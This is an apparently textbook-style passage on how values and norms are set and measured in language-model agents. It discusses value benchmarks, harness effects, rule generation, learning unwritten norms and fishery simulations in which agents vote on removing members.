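Influencing values is the more troubling of these remedies. Support for the smoking bans grew after they took effect, perhaps because people found that they liked clean air. But people can get used to a bad norm. If the city imposed rule A and residents stopped complaining after a year, their weights might then favour it, even though the road past the school would be no safer. If an authority treated such a change as proof that its norm was right, it could justify almost any norm by waiting for people to get used to it.

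## Language-model agents with trained values and written norms

Most of the agents described so far have values that a designer can read as a ranking, a set of weights or a reward for each value. Developers train a language model, by contrast, on a huge amount of text and then adjust it with further examples and feedback. Any resulting priorities are spread over billions of numbers, which nobody can read as a value system. The model also receives norms differently, as sentences in its instructions.

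*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a language model plus a "harness", which is ordinary code that writes the model's prompts, runs the tools it calls, keeps track of the task and calls the model again until the task is finished. Replacing the harness can therefore change the agent's behaviour even if the model stays the same.

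Most of the earlier methods still work for the norms, because they do not depend on what is inside the agent. Crawford and Ostrom's grammar divides a written instruction into the same parts as a traffic rule. A city can still label a norm "safety", or run its vehicles under the norm and count the near-misses. It can also regiment a rule by deleting a road from the map. But a simulation has to include the actual model and harness, since two wordings of the same norm may lead to different behaviour.

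Methods that fix an agent's choices by setting its values, such as Bench-Capon's rankings or the weights of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, do not apply to language-model agents. An operator can write "safety comes before sustainability" in the prompt, but the model still has to interpret that text, and there is no proof of how it will act. Researchers therefore have to infer the agent's values from its behavior.

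### Tasks with a hidden conflict

Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, built a large set of tests for this purpose, which they constructed in five steps:

1. Software turned tasks from existing collections of agent tests into small simulated workplaces, with records that an agent can look up and change. Psychologists reduced 450 candidates to 394.
2. The researchers took 332 values from 28 psychological inventories and paired values from the same inventory.
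3. For each pair, a language model wrote a task that an agent could complete in two ways, one for each value. The task had to read like a dry work instruction. It could not name either value, use a synonym or mention a trade-off.
4. The model also wrote two sample solutions, each with checkpoints, which are actions that would reveal one of the two values.
5. Psychologists checked or rewrote every task, which left 4,335.

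Another language model then reviews the full record of what an agent did and scores several items for each value at 0, 1 or 2 points. The agent's "adherence" to a value is its weighted share of the available points, scaled to a maximum of 10. Three equally weighted items with 2, 1 and 0 points give a score of 5.

The researchers also rank the values in each inventory. They treat every task as a match between two values and estimate a strength θ for each value. Value v beats value u with probability θᵥ / (θᵥ + θᵤ), so a value with strength 3 should win three out of four matches against a value with strength 1.

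In May 2026, Dong and colleagues reported results for 14 models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.5, Llama 3.3 70B, MiniMax M2.7, Qwen3 30B and Qwen3.5 397B. All 14 ran in a simple harness called ReAct, and three also ran in other harnesses, for more than 60,000 runs in total.

The main finding is that the models resemble one another. In an inventory of five moral foundations, care or loyalty came first in 11 of the 14 models. The models' average adherence over all five lay between 5.94 and 6.27. The similar rankings are better evidence of resemblance than the averages. The averages are weak evidence because every task pits two values against each other, so a high score on one will often come with a low score on the other. Models with similar averages can also differ widely on single values. On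 respect for authority, Gemini 3 Flash scored 2.1 and Grok 4.20 scored 7.8.

Groups of language-model agents may also be more uniform than groups of people. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated a well-known experiment in which people agree on a principle for distributing income before they know their own place in society. Both human and artificial groups favoured raising total income while guaranteeing a minimum for the worst-off, but the artificial groups settled on this principle much more often. The agents' judgements also varied with the underlying model and the language of each agent's persona description. A city that consulted simulated residents instead of real ones could therefore miss much of the disagreement among its real residents.

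### What the scores say about safety and nature

The benchmark's rankings cover both security and the protection of nature, in two inventories based on Schwartz's theory. According to the published rankings, the two inventories give different answers:

| Inventory | Values compared | Models that rank security higher |
|---|---|---|
| PVQ40 | Security and nature | 13 of 14 |
| SVS | Security and protecting the environment | 7 of 14 |

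The exception in the first row is Grok 4.20, which ranked security 11th and the environment 47th out of 66 values in the second inventory. Each rank comes from matches against many other values, so it does not show what a model does when safety and nature conflict directly. "Security" is also broader than road safety, since the second inventory's definition includes the stability of society.

Other results suggest the same caution. All 14 models ranked self-transcendence above both of its parts, universalism and benevolence. It came first in ten of them, while benevolence never ranked higher than 18th out of 29. A value's rank seems to depend as much on the tasks written for it as on its name. Only about 26 tasks on average bear on each value, so small differences may also be due to chance.

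The names can mislead in other ways. Dong and colleagues report that privacy was one of the two lowest-scoring values in all 14 models, and conclude that the models' shared profile suppresses individual privacy. But the inventory defines privacy as having time alone, so a low score is weak evidence of whether an agent would reveal someone's medical records.

### Changing the harness and the instructions

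Dong and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 in the harnesses Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw, though not every model in every harness. Changing only the harness moved about three quarters of the adherence scores by more than 1 point, and a quarter by more than 2. They consider this comparable to the differences between model families, but they compare changes in single values with differences between averages, which are naturally smaller. The effects were hard to predict, which matters for designers. Codex lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 6.0 to 3.3 and raised Kimi's from 4.2 to 7.7. A city that tested its fleet's model in one harness would therefore have to test it again in another.

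The researchers then tried to make each model rank the five moral foundations in a new order, chosen to be far from its usual one. They gave the order either in a prompt or as a "skill", a set of instructions built into the harness. They report that 3.7 of the five foundations were in exactly the right place with skills, against 1.3 with prompts. The comparison is tilted towards skills, because the skill figure uses only each model's best harness and the prompt figure uses only ReAct.

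The researchers tried both skills and prompts in seven combinations of model and harness. In the published rankings for those combinations, agents put an average of about 2.7 values in the correct place with skills and 1.0 with prompts. A random order would also average 1.0. Skills worked better, but only one combination, GPT-5.4 in Codex, reproduced the whole order. An operator who writes a ranking of values into an agent's instructions cannot assume that the agent has adopted it.

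### What models choose and what agents do

Dong and colleagues gave four of the models the same tasks as multiple-choice questions, to compare their answers with their actions. The options described the behaviour that each value would favour. The table shows which moral foundation came first in each format. The last column is a rank correlation calculated from the published orders, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

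| Model | First when answering | First when acting | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Care | Loyalty | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Authority | Care | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Care | Fairness | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Loyalty | Fairness | −0.1 |

None of the four agents kept the same value in first place, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept roughly the same order. With only five values, a correlation near 0 can easily arise by chance, but a questionnaire is still a poor substitute for observing these agents at work.

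The mismatch could arise even if the models report their values accurately. The multiple-choice format reveals the conflict by putting both options side by side, but an agent in the middle of a task may never detect it. For example, a vehicle's software might choose the safer road whenever someone asks, yet take the short road past a school during a delivery because the order doesn't mention the school.

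### Norms that a record can check

Since norms reach these agents as text, a language model can also write them, but its drafts may sound right and still be useless. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (Kong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attendance rule for a restaurant that records only check-ins. A model given only the request may write a fluent rule that depends on a tracking system or staff testimony, so nobody could establish a breach.

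Their program, GNRS-Search, settles the content of a rule before it writes any sentence. A rule has five parts:

- scope, meaning whom and what it covers;
- trigger, the situation in which it applies;
- norm, what it obliges, forbids or permits;
- evidence, the records that show whether someone complied;
- procedure, how someone checks compliance and what follows.

Scope, trigger and norm correspond roughly to Crawford and Ostrom's attributes, conditions, deontic operator and aim, and procedure includes their "or else". Evidence is new, and it provides a way to observe the breach, which Dastani and colleagues said enforcement needs. The structure has no separate part for appeals, so a worker whose check-in failed to register would have only the recourse that the procedure provides.

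The program collects possible versions of each part from templates, a description of the workplace, the workplace's records and a language model, and discards any that the records cannot support. It then starts with one complete combination and tries 200 random changes, such as swapping one kind of evidence for another. It always accepts a change that raises an internal score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck on the first tolerable rule. With the published settings, it accepts a 0.08 drop in the score 37% of the time. After the search, it turns the best combination into prose.

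Kong and colleagues tested the program in August 2026 on 88 goals, such as regulating attendance or protecting property. They compared it with direct prompting and with several stronger methods, including picking the best of eight drafts and having the model revise its own draft. GPT-5.1 graded the rules for specificity, executability, fluency, readability and faithfulness to the goal, with the method used to write them hidden. Average quality rose from 68.8% to 81.0%. The researchers also tried the program on 53 tasks derived from real policies, such as the GitLab handbook.

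These grades measure whether a rule is clear and checkable, not whether it promotes the value behind it. In the invented delivery fleet, "Vehicles must drive considerately near the school" would rightly score badly, because no log records whether a vehicle drives considerately. "Vehicles must take the ring road in school hours, as shown by the route log" should score well, even if the ring road turned out to be more dangerous. The city would still have to measure near-misses to find out whether the rule improved safety.

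### Norms that nobody has written down

Many norms exist only in the way people treat those who break them. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether a language model can work out such a norm. In the experiment, a newcomer joins two other agents to debate difficult exam questions. The other two share their reasoning only with those who follow an unstated norm, and they answer "No response" if the newcomer breaks it.

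The 48 norms were deliberately silly so that the newcomer could not know them from its training. One required answers of more than 400 words, and another required writing "brimble" instead of "because". The newcomer was Gemma-3 4B, a small model, and the two established members were GPT-5-nano. Following the norm helped the newcomers, because those that gained access to the established members' reasoning answered more questions correctly.

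With only a memory of its last ten debates, the newcomer almost never learned the norm, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. Using Claude Sonnet in place of the small model made little difference. Wynn and colleagues then added a component that looks for a norm and edits the newcomer's answer to fit it. They tried four versions:

- One rewrites the answer to resemble those of the established members.
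- Another first states the rule it has inferred and then applies it.
- A third keeps a record of what each member seems to expect.
- The last compares answers that the others accepted with answers they ignored.

All of them helped considerably, but success varied with the type of norm and with the model that powered the component.

The more revealing test gave the established members some pointless habits besides the real norm. In one case the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the members also used a triangle, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". The component treated all four as required in every answer. Versions that followed the norm more closely also copied more of the habits, and kept doing so when the researchers penalised it. Comparing accepted with ignored answers reduced the problem but did not solve it.

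Copying an arbitrary habit, such as the triangle, is harmless, but agents can copy harmful habits in the same way. Suppose older delivery vehicles slow down at the school gate and also leave their heaters running at the depot. A new vehicle that copied them would adopt both the safety norm and the waste of energy. An agent that knew the purpose of the safety norm could tell the two habits apart. The experiment deliberately uses silly norms that serve no evident value, so it probably understates how well models would learn norms with an obvious purpose.

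### A fishery that cannot feed everyone

Researchers have also tested whether language models can manage a shared resource without exhausting it, most notably in the GovSim simulation (2024). Its agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and alternate between deciding how much to take and discussing it. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models of that time sustained the resource, mostly because they failed to reason about the long-term effects of what they took. Larger commercial models survived more often, according to *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026). *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists GovSim's five measures as survival time, survival rate, total gain, inequality and overuse.

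*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) adds hunger and laws to the fishery. Five agents fish for up to 12 rounds. The fish they leave in the lake double before the next round, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round, and one that cannot cover a shortfall from its savings drops out for good. A full lake of 100 units can yield 50 per round, more than the 35 that five agents need. In the harshest version, the capacity falls to 56, so the lake can yield only 28 units per round, exactly enough for four agents.

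In some runs the agents could also make laws. An agent wrote a law as a short computer program, software tested it on a copy of the fishery, and it took effect if a majority voted for it. Laws could limit catches, impose penalties, redistribute savings or remove a member. The experiment used eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, Qwen 3.5 Flash and 122B, and Mistral Small 4 and Large 3. Each figure in the table is the share of 40 runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

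| Fishery | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of fish | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough, with no slack | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for five | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the first row is not statistically significant after Rehm's correction for six comparisons. Even without laws, the plentiful lake and at least one agent survived to the end in 72.5% of runs. So these models can often sustain a plentiful resource, but they rarely plan ahead for a shrinking one.

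The harshest version comes close to a conflict between sustainability and safety, because the agents cannot live on the lake's yield and keep all five members. The agents recognized this and proposed laws to remove members, but rejected almost all of them. Across the three fisheries, laws with an identified victim in their test run made up 16.9% of proposals, and only 1.6% of those laws passed. Letting the models reason at length before acting raised survival from 2.5% to 27.5%, always by removing someone. Starting with 100 units in a common treasury also raised it to 27.5%, and all five members survived in ten of those eleven successes. Like the storm barrier in the Eastern Scheldt, the treasury served both values better than sacrificing one for the other.

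Rehm then held one removal law fixed and changed only what the voters read. When the lake could not feed everyone, agents voted for their own removal in 34% of cases. That share rose to 91% after a note about duty to the community and fell to 2.5% after one about self-interest. Telling voters that removal requires a proven violation and a prior warning lowered support for removing another agent by 28 percentage points, while telling them that the agent would die lowered it by only 10. Yet voters reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots under every wording.

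In a further test, a law that removed a named agent at once passed 8.3% of the time. The same law passed 54.7% of the time when the removal would happen only in a later crisis and the ballot named nobody. Two thirds of the voters on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most had noticed it. Part of the difference may be reasonable, since a delayed removal may never be needed. But when voters were told whom the delayed version would remove, support fell to 32.6%, although the law was the same.

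### Should an agent's values be written out?

When researchers write values out explicitly, readers can check them. In CAVA, for example, anyone can follow the arguments behind a decision. With a language model, a city could not look up how many kilowatt-hours the fleet would use to prevent a near-miss. One added sentence could change whether Rehm's agents appeared devoted to the community or to themselves.

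Those who prefer trained models can reply that explicit values, like CAVA's contexts, cover only what somebody foresaw. A language model that reads about a school fair on Saturday can infer that children will be near the short road, although no rule mentions fairs. Writing values out also does not settle whether they are the right ones, as the objections to RAWL·E's principle show.

Explicit models can also be unstable. When the city added a useless fourth route to its list, a weighted sum reversed the ranking of two others. But a reader can trace that reversal to the arithmetic and correct it. When a new harness changes a language model's priorities, the operator can only reword the instructions or retrain the model, then test it again.

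We learn to trust people, whose values are also hidden, by watching them, and we can test a trained model in a similar way for situations that resemble the tests. A city could give the model thousands of imaginary trips and estimate how it trades off energy use against near-misses. But the claimed advantage of trained models lies in situations that nobody foresaw, which the tests are least likely to cover. A defender of trained values can fairly discount part of Rehm's result, because an agent that puts the community first after reading about its duty is arguably following instructions, but the effect of naming the victim is harder to discount.

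Wynn and colleagues argue that the usual training methods align a model with individuals, or with an average over many of them, rather than with the norms of the particular group it joins. If so, trained values do not cover every unforeseen context either. Their experiment supports this for arbitrary norms but provides less evidence about norms that follow from familiar values.

The two approaches can also share the work. In the invented fleet, a language model could read the school's notices and estimate the probability p that a trip will meet conditions like those of school hours. An explicit rule would then choose the road. By the earlier estimates, the ring road prevents 16.7 near-misses per 10,000 trips in school hours and 1.4 at other times, and uses an extra 10,000 kWh. If the council is willing to use 3,000 kWh to prevent a near-miss, the detour is worthwhile when

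$$3{,}000\,\big(16.7\,p+1.4\,(1-p)\big)\;\ge\;10{,}000$$

which means when p is at least about one in eight. The council's exchange rate is then open to anyone who wants to dispute it. The model's estimate is still opaque, but it concerns a fact, so the city can compare it with what happened. If the model gives a probability of one in eight on 80 afternoons, the conditions should occur on about ten of them.
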